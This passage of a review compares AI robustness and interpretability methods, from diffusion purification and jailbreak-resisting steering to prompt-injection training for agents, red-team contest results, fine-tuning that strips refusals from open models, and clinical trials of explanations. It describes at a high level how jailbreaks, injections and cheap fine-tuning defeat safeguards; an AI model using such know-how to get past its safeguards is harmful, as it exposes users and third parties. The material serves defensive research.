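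The other reason was randomness. The purifier adds different noise each time, so an image that fails to fool the classifier once may succeed on another try. Suppose every attacked image has an independent 30% chance of fooling the classifier on each try. A single test would give 70% robust accuracy, but over ten tries only about 3% of images would be classified correctly every time. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) reports that purification collapses when tests account for this randomness. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) also found that testing once underestimates the risk.

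*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the random numbers the purifier would use, and concluded that purifiers withstand attacks mostly through randomness rather than by removing the adversarial changes to the image. It proposes training the diffusion model on attacked images, which is adversarial training applied to the purifier instead of the classifier.

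Purification might still be useful against unfamiliar attacks. *DBLP* (2025) found that adversarial training protected well against the kind of change used in training but poorly against others. However, *TARO* (2026) reports that accuracy with two standard purifiers fell to 0.0% under smooth changes designed by Kassis and colleagues. Those changes have no per-pixel limit, so an adversarially trained network might have failed too.

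*NADD* (2026) reports that its purifier did worse than adversarial training under a multi-step attack that averages over the randomness, but better under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is poorly suited to testing random defences, which probably explains the better result more than the purifier's robustness does.

### Correcting a language model while it runs

Assogba and colleagues compared latent adversarial training with a method added after training that uses sparse autoencoders. They gave a language model each harmful request twice, once alone and once inside a jailbreak, and recorded which of the autoencoder's features changed on the words of the request itself. From 2,020 pairs, they selected the features that changed most consistently. One feature in Llama averaged 11.9 on plain requests and 2.7 inside jailbreaks. While the model is in use, their method adds back the missing 9.2, multiplied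 by an adjustable strength.

For any fixed choice of features and strength, this amounts to adding the same list of numbers at one layer, so it needs almost no computation. The table shows safety, which is 100 minus the average harmfulness of the replies, followed by usefulness, an average of scores for knowledge, following instructions and fluency. The mild setting loses at most 10 points on any of those three scores:

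| Model (safety / usefulness) | No added defence | Latent adversarial training | Addition, mild | Addition, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 / 74.2 | 91.3 / 65.5 | 63.3 / 70.7 | 99.6 / 32.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 / 84.4 | 99.3 / 60.8 | 70.5 / 80.5 | 98.9 / 21.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 / 84.2 | 99.8 / 35.9 | 74.1 / 80.3 | 99.3 / 31.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 / 84.7 | 79.5 / 83.1 | 70.4 / 79.5 | 99.2 / 36.5 |

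In Assogba and colleagues' table, latent adversarial training reached higher peak safety only on the larger Gemma, by 0.4 points, although their text says it did so on both Gemma models and Qwen. Peak safety matters little here because the strongest setting makes all four models unusable. At a usable setting, latent adversarial training did better on Qwen in both safety and usefulness, and on the smaller Gemma it gained far more safety for a moderate loss of usefulness.

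Llama is the exception, because training cut its instruction-following score from 84.5 to 17.4. Assogba and colleagues report that the later addition could make it similarly safe with much less damage. Sheshadri and colleagues had trained a closely related model that still answered nearly all harmless requests, so the training settings used here may have been a poor fit for Llama.

The models, test prompts and graders were the same for both methods, but latent adversarial training used about twice as much data. The comparison also lacks an adaptive attack. Assogba and colleagues tried the rewording attack PAIR, but it was not designed to target the added method, and they report no PAIR results for latent adversarial training.

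### Separate safety classifiers

A separate classifier can screen what users send to a language model and what it writes back. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, a well-known example, were trained on artificial conversations generated from written rules about what to allow. Their successor also uses some of the language model's internal activations, so it is not entirely separate from the model.

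Assogba and colleagues tested a simpler classifier, OpenAI's Moderation API, on models that already had refusal training. Screening prompts with it raised safety scores to between 78.9 and 84.3 in the main tests. Latent adversarial training was about as safe on Qwen and clearly safer on the other three models. The classifier appears not to reduce usefulness only because the researchers reused the undefended models' usefulness scores, which don't account for harmless requests the classifier would have blocked.

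The same figures give a rough test of whether the layers fail independently. In the main tests, screening prompts removed 46% to 64% of the harm that got past the model's own refusals, but under PAIR it removed only 22% to 27%. Rewording that gets a model to comply apparently also makes a filter less likely to flag the request. Screening still helps, but multiplying the two failure rates as if they were independent would greatly overstate the protection.

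### Explanations of finished models

Adding a concept layer to a finished network may reduce accuracy only slightly more than training one in. On bird species, accuracy fell by 3.0 points with the layer De Santis and colleagues added afterwards and by 2.4 points with the bottleneck Koh and colleagues trained jointly. These results are not matched, because the underlying networks differ, Koh and colleagues used hand-labelled attributes, and De Santis and colleagues limited each answer to about five concepts to reduce leakage. Without that limit, their accuracy might have been higher and their explanations less faithful.

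Attribution maps have a poorer record. In 2018, as a basic test of faithfulness, Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the parameters of trained networks and found that some popular maps hardly changed. Rudin suggests that maps can mislead in this way because many tend to highlight edges, which are in the same place whichever category the map is supposed to explain. A map that does change after scrambling depends on the parameters, but it could still misrepresent them.

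Tools for trained language models can find important internal features without showing what they mean. Assogba and colleagues looked up automatic descriptions of the 25 features that their method ranked highest in Llama. The first description was about freedom of speech, which seems relevant, but others were about musicians, health-conscious drinks and Java code. The passages associated with the "musicians" feature often mentioned dangerous behaviour, which the description had missed. All 25 features were weaker in jailbreaks, and 19 were never active there. This suggests that jailbreaks work partly by suppressing what the model would normally detect in a harmful request, which is useful to know even if the descriptions are wrong.

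### Choosing a method

For decisions based on tables of meaningful data, it makes sense to try an interpretable model first, because it may be as accurate as an opaque one and the rules people read are the ones it uses to decide. Where a task needs an opaque model, experiments on that model are more reliable evidence of how it works than a simpler model built to imitate it.

For image classifiers, adversarial training is the better choice when an attacker can change each pixel only up to a known limit. For certified robustness within a small radius, a denoiser with a fine-tuned classifier is better if the user can wait for thousands of passes, while a Lipschitz network suits a system that must certify its answers immediately. Developers of language models have good reason to use both training and filters, since nobody has shown that either is enough on its own.

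Several of the most useful comparisons seem to be missing. Researchers could give adversarial training and purification the same total computation and test both against the same attacks, with repeated tries allowed. They could also test latent adversarial training and a safety classifier against attackers who know each defence, and count the harmless requests each one blocks. Talluri notes that the work showing that purification collapses covered only images, which leaves text and audio untested.

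For explanations, a fair test would use two copies of the same network and the same list of concepts. One copy would be trained with the concept layer and the other would have it fitted afterwards, and the test would compare leakage and the effect of corrections in each. A similar test for language models would compare Steerling's built-in concepts with a sparse autoencoder fitted to an otherwise identical model. Rudin proposed requiring organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task, which would routinely produce some of this evidence.

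## Do trained-in defences hold once a model is in use?

Most of the figures so far come from tests in which researchers attacked a model under conditions they chose. People who attack a model in use pick their own methods and can keep trying, so a defence may do much worse than its published score. Who ran the attacks in a test largely determines how much it reveals about how a defence will do in use.

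### What each kind of test can show

Fixed benchmarks, which are stored sets of attacks run against every model, provide the weakest evidence. They test whether a new model resists attacks that worked on older ones, but not whether it resists attacks adapted to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences for language models and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although attack success rates for most had originally been reported as near zero.

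A developer's own adaptive tests are more demanding, because the attacker responds to what the model does. But the developer also decides how strong the attacker is, when to stop and which results to publish. Using outside testers reduces this conflict of interest, though they often depend on the developer for access. Public contests go further by offering many people with different ideas cash prizes for finding attacks that work.

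Records of real attacks are the best evidence of what attackers do, but they are also the scarcest. Talluri found no field studies of attacks on systems in production among the nine sources he reviewed. He says long-term studies of how attacks change are also lacking because they would need sustained monitoring, which no academic laboratory does at scale. Attack records would also miss attacks that nobody has noticed or tried yet, so a model with a clean record might still do badly in a contest.

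### Training against an automated attacker

Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to resist prompt injection when it works as an agent, a language model that can use other programs, for instance to read email or make a payment. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the developers built the training data from conversations in which the model uses such programs. They used an automated attack program to generate strong injections and planted these in the conversations. They then supplied replies showing the behaviour they wanted, keeping these close to what the original model would have written so that training would not lower the quality of its answers. They fine-tuned the model on this data and added reinforcement learning, which needs no prepared replies. They present the result as one layer of protection alongside external defences.

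With this method, the model learns to resist whatever the attack program finds, and a program that finds more attacks may not be a better teacher. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. They ran two published attack programs against the same small model on 560 practice tasks, retrained a copy of the model on each program's successful attacks, and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen:

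| Attack program | Practice tasks broken | Successful attacks collected | Worst result after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 19 of 40 tasks hijacked |
| RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 11 of 40 tasks hijacked |

The larger collection produced the weaker defence. The gap of eight tasks out of 40 could be partly due to chance, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers think this is because an attack program tends to reuse a trick once it works. Both programs check for variety, but they do so by comparing wording, so thousands of attacks may be variations on a few tricks.

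The PIPETTE training system sorts successful attacks by technique and rewards the attack program for finding new techniques. It also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. After this training, stored attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average on AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks. Attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. When nobody was attacking it, the trained agent completed 64.95% of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, up from 61.86% before training, a gain of three tasks.

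OpenAI trains its recent models against GPT-Red, a language model that learned to find attacks through self-play. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company built it because existing ways of finding weaknesses could not keep up with the models, and because the latest models already scored near the maximum on the usual robustness tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, reports that resistance to hidden instructions in GPT-Red's tests rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per query. The failure rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about one-eighteenth of its earlier level.

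An outside test shows a smaller gain. The security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 attacks from its public contests. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra. If the attempts were independent, the success rates per attempt would be about 2.1% and 0.6%, an improvement of three to four times rather than eighteen. Part of the difference may arise because OpenAI's internal tests use the same kind of attacker as its training.

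OpenAI addressed this problem more directly in its jailbreak tests. In one test, half of the stored prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. A second test used attackers that adapt over several turns and were quite different from any used in training. Astra did better than earlier models on both tests.

### How repeated attempts add up

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

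$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attack attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, so the attacker succeeds at least once about 63% of the time. To keep the risk over 100 attempts below 1%, a developer would need to reduce the attacker's success rate to about 0.01% per attempt.

An attacker can plant one instruction on a popular web page and get another attempt each time an agent reads it. At a success rate of 0.2%, a million visits would result in about 2,000 hijacked agents.

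Real attempts are not independent, and published results for Anthropic's Claude models show how much this matters. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for one to 100 attempts on a Gray Swan test, and VentureBeat gives figures for up to 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 when it controls a computer through its graphical interface. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results for two newer models. In this table, the third column applies the formula above to the success rate for a single attempt:

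| Model | Attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The measured rates are all lower than the formula predicts. A likely reason is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success on 63% of the tasks and no chance on the other 37%. The overall success rates over one, ten and 100 attempts would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly what The Decoder reports for Opus 4.5. Other mixtures would fit too, but if something like this is true, repeated attempts are very dangerous on the vulnerable tasks and harmless on the rest. The average success rate would then be a poor guide to the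 risk for a company that uses the model for one particular job.

Gray Swan's benchmark draws its 15 attempts from attacks that contestants wrote earlier, often against other models. Someone who spent 15 attempts studying Opus 5 itself might have a success rate above 2.0%.

### Results that mix training with filters

A system card may describe the model alone or the product, which can include filters and extra instructions. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports both. In the graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases. Safeguards lowered the latter figure to 57.1%, so a reader given only that number would have overestimated what training had achieved. The setting mattered even more than the safeguards, since the same kind of attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding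 environment without safeguards.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. The result is for Anthropic's own software, so filters may have contributed. The result also doesn't rule out a low success rate. If the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, a true success rate of 2.3% would produce no successes about 5% of the time. Extra instructions can also affect a model's behaviour. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on its own website, where safety instructions precede each conversation, than when outside developers used the model without them.

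OpenAI ran Astra's jailbreak tests without the classifiers used in its products, so those results are better evidence about training. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyberattack tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training techniques. The prompts were designed to break earlier models, which partly explains why Sol did badly. But OpenAI enabled safeguards on the version of Astra used in the Gray Swan test, so the fall from 27.0% to 8.5% may not come from training alone.

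Comparing developers is harder still. In the figures that Schneier quotes from Anthropic, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeed within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, while OpenAI's own card gives 27.0% for the same model on what appears to be another version of the same benchmark. That seven-point difference is larger than the one between Opus 5 (2.0%) and Astra (8.5%), so these results do not establish that Opus 5 is four times as robust as Astra.

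### Public contests

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a contest on Gray Swan's website in which people competed for money to make AI agents break their rules. In one example, a participant talked an assistant into retrieving and revealing another patient's medical records. Participants submitted 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios, and more than 60,000 succeeded, about one in thirty. The organisers also tried a selection of strong attacks on 19 models, and nearly all of the models broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. More capable models were not reliably more robust.

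The contest belongs to a series that Gray Swan still runs. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports a new version in October 2026 that focuses on agents and offers $300,000 in prizes. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 19 contests since September 2024, with 147 models and 8.5 million conversations. In the newest, which ran from 16 to 27 November 2026, the share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 230 tries for an even chance of breaking the first model and about six for the second.

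The success rate per attempt depends on the contestants as well as the model. Beginners and people trying out odd ideas lower it, while experts who reuse a working attack raise it. Gray Swan also hides the models' names, which makes the ranking fairer but prevents contestants from using what they know about a particular model. A real attacker usually knows which product they are attacking.

Gray Swan uses attacks from its contests in benchmarks, which it keeps private so that developers cannot train on them. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* summarises the December 2026 results for prompt injection. Within 15 attacks, prompt injection succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind, compared with 94.3% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Safeguards against requests for help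 with chemical and biological weapons weakened under sustained pressure. Gray Swan reports that single attempts against GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, succeeded 1.4% of the time for chemical requests and 2.9% for biological requests.

Gray Swan says it funds its own public evaluations and controls the findings. It also works with the companies it tests, including OpenAI on the Astra card and Nvidia on new benchmarks. The poor result for an Nvidia model suggests that these ties have not stopped Gray Swan from publishing unfavourable figures.

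### Fine-tuning after release

Nemotron 3.5 Super VL is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters. In the tracker's results, such models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, points out that a company running an open-weight model on its own computers would want good behaviour built in by default. The developer's filters are not part of the parameters, so the company would have to install them separately.

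Further training can also weaken trained-in defences. If none of the new examples involves a refusal, nothing in the loss rewards the model for continuing to refuse, and an update that improves its answers may make it less likely to decline harmful requests. Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply, so a slight shift there may be enough to let a harmful answer begin.

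In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on only ten harmful examples, for less than 20 US cents. They also found that fine-tuning on ordinary data with no harmful content weakened refusals, though by less. A business that adapts a model to its own customer service could therefore make it less safe by accident.

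A company that keeps its parameters private can screen the training examples its customers upload, test the resulting model and keep its filters running. Nobody can impose these checks on someone who has downloaded a model. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen and colleagues (2023) spent less than $200 and used one graphics processor to fine-tune a large open model so that it refused only about 1% of harmful requests.

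Some researchers have tried to train models whose refusals survive fine-tuning. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) simulated fine-tuning attacks during training, much as adversarial training simulates attacks on the input. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), also by Qi and colleagues, then showed that modest changes to the fine-tuning procedure could defeat defences of this kind. An attacker who has the parameters can choose how to train and for how long, and so is much harder to defend against than one who can only write prompts. Trained-in refusals in an open-weight model therefore offer little protection against someone willing to retrain it, though they do protect against users who can only prompt it.

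### Image classifiers outside the laboratory

An image classifier also meets conditions that its training did not cover. Suppose a developer adversarially trains a classifier on clear photographs and then installs it in a camera where fog is common. Fog may lower its accuracy even without an attack, and smaller changes may be enough to make it misclassify the images it still gets right. Attacks within the usual size limit could then succeed more often than they did in testing.

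*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested 706 robust models with 23 changes in the kind of image, such as different weather or a different source of photographs, and six kinds of attack the models had not been trained against. Robust accuracy fell severely on average. But the models that were most robust on familiar images also tended to be most robust on unfamiliar ones, and the relationship was nearly linear. The usual rankings therefore help in choosing a model, even though the scores behind them overstate how well it will do. The paper used this relationship to predict that existing training methods were unlikely to achieve high robustness under these changes, however well they did on the standard test.

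Unfamiliar attacks can do even more damage. Talluri summarises a 2023 study in which Dai and colleagues tested 16 models with nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could use whichever attack worked best, accuracy was worse than random guessing, even for models whose average across the attacks had improved. The same group later kept training a model as new attacks appeared. This helped the model stay resistant to older attacks but did not guarantee resistance to kinds it had not been trained on.

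Products can be harder to attack than the classifiers inside them. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested published attacks against the sign-recognition systems in commercially sold cars. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but most did not work on other systems. The overall success rate was much lower than earlier experiments on research models had suggested.

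One probable reason is that many of these systems keep a sign in memory after detecting it. Suppose a car processes 30 images as it approaches an altered stop sign, and the sign has a 95% chance of escaping detection in each. If one detection is enough to store the sign and the results are independent, the sign has only about a 21% chance ($0.95^{30}$) of escaping detection altogether. The same memory makes it easier to create a false sign, because an attack that produces one in only 5% of images would succeed at least once about 79% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, since successive images are similar and a real system may wait for several detections. Because the memory is part of the surrounding software, the low success rates are not evidence that adversarial training works on the road.

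Real attackers often seem to use simpler methods than the gradient calculations that dominate academic work. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) examined fraudulent web pages that had got past a commercial deep-learning detector designed to catch imitations of well-known brands. The criminals had used simple tricks such as blurring or cropping a logo, and the researchers found little sign of gradient calculations. A company running such a detector might gain more from training on altered logos than from training against changes of 8/255 per pixel.

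Such evidence could go out of date if defences improve or attacks become easier to produce. Criminals have no reason to calculate gradients while blurring a logo is enough. Talluri cites a 2025 study in which Carlini and colleagues asked language-model agents to break published image defences. The best agent broke 75% of the defences in simplified exercises but only 13% of those in real research code, while a stronger language model broke 54% and 21% respectively. Models have improved a great deal since then, so an attacker today may need much less expertise than the criminals of 2022 would have.

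### A legal duty without a record

The European Union's AI Act could eventually produce more systematic evidence. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, providers must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks, explicitly including adversarial examples. The article does not prescribe a method, so a provider could rely on adversarial training, filters or both. It sets no minimum robust accuracy, and what counts as "appropriate" will depend heavily on technical standards. Talluri cites an analysis by Panfili and colleagues that found legal difficulties in matching the article's terms to those of machine-learning research.

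The Article 15 duty does not yet apply. Most high-risk systems were originally due to comply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed the high-risk requirements, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until then, there will be no Article 15 compliance records that could show whether trained-in defences work in practice.

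## Do built-in explanations help the people who use them?

An explanation that worked during development can still fail in use. It may stop describing the model accurately when the data change, people may misunderstand it, or they may understand it but make no better decisions. Researchers can check an explanation's faithfulness to the model by changing the input or the model, and they can check whether people understand it by asking them to predict what the model will do. They have to compare people's decisions with and without the explanation to find out whether it improves them.

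### Finding a mistake before use

In the best-known success, Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 an additive model of the risk of dying from pneumonia. Hospitals could have used it to decide which patients to treat at home. One of its terms lowered the predicted risk for patients with asthma, which doctors knew to be wrong. Hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment had saved many of them. Suppose 10% of other patients die, and asthma raises the death rate to 20% under ordinary care, but intensive care cuts it to 8%. The records would then show asthma patients dying less often, and a hospital that relied on a model trained on those records would send home people who need urgent treatment.

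The asthma effect was a separate term in the model, so the researchers could see it and remove it. A deep network trained on the same records might have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing. But people recognised the mistake because they already knew that asthma was dangerous. If the model had been equally wrong about an obscure blood test, they might have taken the error for a discovery. The experts in the pneumonia case also examined the whole model before anyone relied on it, whereas a doctor using a model has one patient to consider and only a few minutes.

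### A points score for seizures

Critically ill patients can have seizures with no outward sign, and doctors can detect these only by recording the brain's electrical activity (EEG), sometimes for days. The equipment and people trained to read the recordings are scarce. 2HELPS2B is a points score that estimates a patient's risk of seizures, which helps staff decide how long to monitor. A program called RiskSLIM learned the score from 5,427 recordings and was restricted to using few factors and small whole numbers (Struck, 2017). Five factors, such as an earlier seizure or isolated spikes in the recording, count for one point each, and brief bursts of a particular rhythm count for two.

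The score is the entire calculation, so its explanation stays faithful on any data. What may change from one hospital to another is the risk that goes with each total. Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, checked this on the records of 2,111 new patients at six centres:

| Score | Predicted risk | Patients with seizures, original data | Patients with seizures, new data |
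|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 or more | 88% | 84% | 93% |

The average error rose only from 2.7% to 4.0%, although new patients with scores of 1 or higher had slightly more seizures than predicted. Struck and colleagues also recommend monitoring patients who score 0 for one hour, those who score 1 for 12 hours, and those who score higher for at least 24 hours, which leaves a 3% to 4% chance of missing a seizure in the first three days. All of these results come from existing records. The researchers left it to later studies to test whether patients do better when doctors use the score and whether it saves money in practice.

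The most widely quoted result is a 63.6% cut in monitoring time per patient after a year of use at two hospitals. *Simple Machine Learning Scorecard for Seizures is Saving Lives*, a Duke University press article by Kingery, reports this figure and a saving of $6.1 million, but it mentions no control group and does not explain how the cut was measured. Its claim that hospitals could monitor nearly three times as many patients appears to restate the same figure, since 1/0.364 is about 2.7. The article gives no numbers for deaths or recoveries.

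A published study from Texas found a much smaller effect. Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting*, added the score to EEG reports at three hospital sites and compared the following four months with the two months before. There was no control group during the same period, so other changes at the hospitals could have contributed. The table shows the average length of monitoring for patients without seizures:

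| Score | Before | After | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.4 hours | 16.4 hours | 1 hour |
| 1 | 27.6 hours | 22.0 hours | 12 hours |
| 2 | 30.8 hours | 26.0 hours | 24 hours |

Valaparla and colleagues report a reduction of 22.5%, short of their target of 30%. Their figure matches the fall from December, which had the longer time of the two months before the change, to February, which had the shortest time of the months after it. Across all the patients in the table, the average fell from 26.6 to 22.6 hours, or 15%. The fall would be about 19% if the patients before and after the change had had the same mix of scores.

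Staff also kept monitoring patients with a score of 0 for 16 times as long as recommended. Some patients were heavily sedated, which can affect the recording, and some had suffered a cardiac arrest, after which doctors may use EEG to judge the chance of recovery as well as to look for seizures. The extra monitoring may therefore have been partly justified, but it shows that a clear recommendation can have little effect by itself.

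The safety evidence is thin. Valaparla and colleagues report that no low-risk patient had a seizure, but they had excluded everyone who had one during monitoring. They report that all 18 patients excluded for this reason scored above 2, which is more reassuring but fits poorly with the earlier study. At the predicted rate of 27%, about ten of the 38 patients who scored 2 should have had seizures, so the Texas staff may have been assigning points differently. A score of 2 counted as low risk in the Texas study, whereas Struck and colleagues put it in the high-risk group. After monitoring ended, staff could not have detected seizures without outward signs.

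*Application of the 2HELPS2B Score for Seizure Detection in the ICU* (Whalen, Aseem and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar before-and-after comparison with 235 patients in North Carolina. Monitoring became shorter, and staff detected seizures as often as before in low- and medium-risk patients. The detection rate fell markedly in high-risk patients, but there were too few of these patients to tell whether shorter monitoring was the cause.

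In Duke Today's *A Tool That Helps Predict a Brain-Damaging Seizure* (2025), Brandon Westover, who helped develop the score, estimates that at least 90% of hospitals with EEG services in intensive care will use it. One reason he gives is its simplicity, since staff can add up the points without a computer. That is an advantage of a readable model, though none of these studies compared the score with an unreadable model that predicts equally well.

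### Understanding a model without using it better

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran randomised experiments with 3,800 people. They showed participants models that made identical predictions but differed in how many factors they used and whether people could see the calculation. Any difference in people's decisions therefore had to come from the presentation.

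People who saw a clear model with few factors understood it well enough to be better at predicting its output, but they were no better at following it when doing so would have helped them. They were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. For instance, someone checking how a model adds up the value of a flat's rooms and floor area might overlook that the flat is unusual and the total is absurd.

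The two tasks differ, so this finding does not necessarily contradict the pneumonia case. Caruana and colleagues were looking for errors in the rule, which a readable model shows directly. Participants in the experiments had to spot individual cases where the rule did not apply, which required looking at the cases themselves.

People may also take an explanation as a sign that the answer is right. *HIVE* (2021) tested one post hoc method of explaining image classifiers, Grad-CAM, and three built-in designs, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. Participants recruited online generally believed that a prediction was correct once they saw an explanation for it. The paper attributes this to confirmation bias and warns that people will probably trust even wrong explanations.

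*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises how HIVE tested prototype models. Participants had to give fine-grained ratings of vague qualities and could not see the models' similarity scores. A low score might have warned them of a poor match. The criticism makes it harder to use HIVE to rank the four methods, but it weakens the finding about trust less, because that finding also covered methods without prototypes.

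### Trials with clinicians

Doctors know more about their subject than online volunteers do, so they might use explanations better. In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum*, Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested a prototype model that sorts EEG recordings into six patterns, including seizures. Eight medical workers, none of them EEG specialists, classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart. One group had the model's help the first time, and the other group the second time. Average accuracy was 47% without help and 71% with it, and all eight people did better with help.

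The study's design can't show how much the explanation contributed, because the model gave people its suggested answer, its estimated probabilities and a similar recording all at once. Someone who ignored the similar recording and copied the answer might have improved just as much. The study also used recordings on which experts largely agreed, which were probably easier than those on a ward.

The prototype model was at least as accurate as an ordinary network on all six patterns. But Barnett and colleagues started its training from the ordinary network's parameters, so the extra training may have helped as much as the prototypes did.

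Its explanations are less complete than they look. Barnett and colleagues write that the explanations have "perfect fidelity" to the model's decisions by design. That is true of the final steps, but they acknowledge that a clinician still has to guess which qualities made the network treat two recordings as similar. For each recording in the test set, they found the ten others that the network treated as most similar. For seizures, only 31% of these neighbours were also seizures. That was better than the ordinary network's 23%, but a doctor who expects similar cases to share a diagnosis would still often be misled.

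They also tested the model on patients from a second hospital, where its average AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.85. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random example of a pattern above a random example of anything else. The model still predicted fairly well, but that does not establish that the similar cases it displays are equally good at the second hospital.

A study of melanoma diagnosis by Chanda and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the explanation. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the study's data, describes how 116 clinicians diagnosed 15 images of skin lesions unaided, then with a model's diagnosis, then with its explanation as well. The model had learned to predict features that dermatologists recognise and to infer the diagnosis from them, so that part of the explanation was built in, while post hoc heatmaps showed where the features were. Chanda and colleagues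 reported in 2024 that the explanations increased clinicians' confidence and trust but did not clearly improve accuracy further. Clinicians saw the same lesions in all three conditions, always in the same order, so familiarity could account for some of the extra confidence.

Other clinical studies have asked clinicians for their opinions instead of measuring their decisions. *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation* (2025) had three dermatologists fill in questionnaires about a system's reports, and *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) had one radiologist review ProtoPNet's output on 30 images. These opinions measure plausibility, but they are poor evidence that clinicians would diagnose more accurately with the explanations.

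The most favourable recent evidence comes from *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), which reports two user studies of built-in explanations. People working with a concept bottleneck model did better than both people working alone and people using an AI system that gave no explanation, but only when they found the task difficult, could easily identify the concepts and actively interacted with the model.

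### Why corrections may fail at work

Those conditions are hard to meet. Koh and colleagues took their corrections from the datasets' labels, but a real user has to notice which concept the model got wrong and know its correct value.

Suppose a model correctly judges whether a feature is present in 90 scans out of 100, a doctor does so in 80, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 26 scans. A doctor who overrules the model every time would fix about 8 errors and introduce about 18. Corrections help only if the person is right more often than the model when they disagree, which is more likely for an easily seen feature such as "blue wings" than for a subtle texture in an X-ray.

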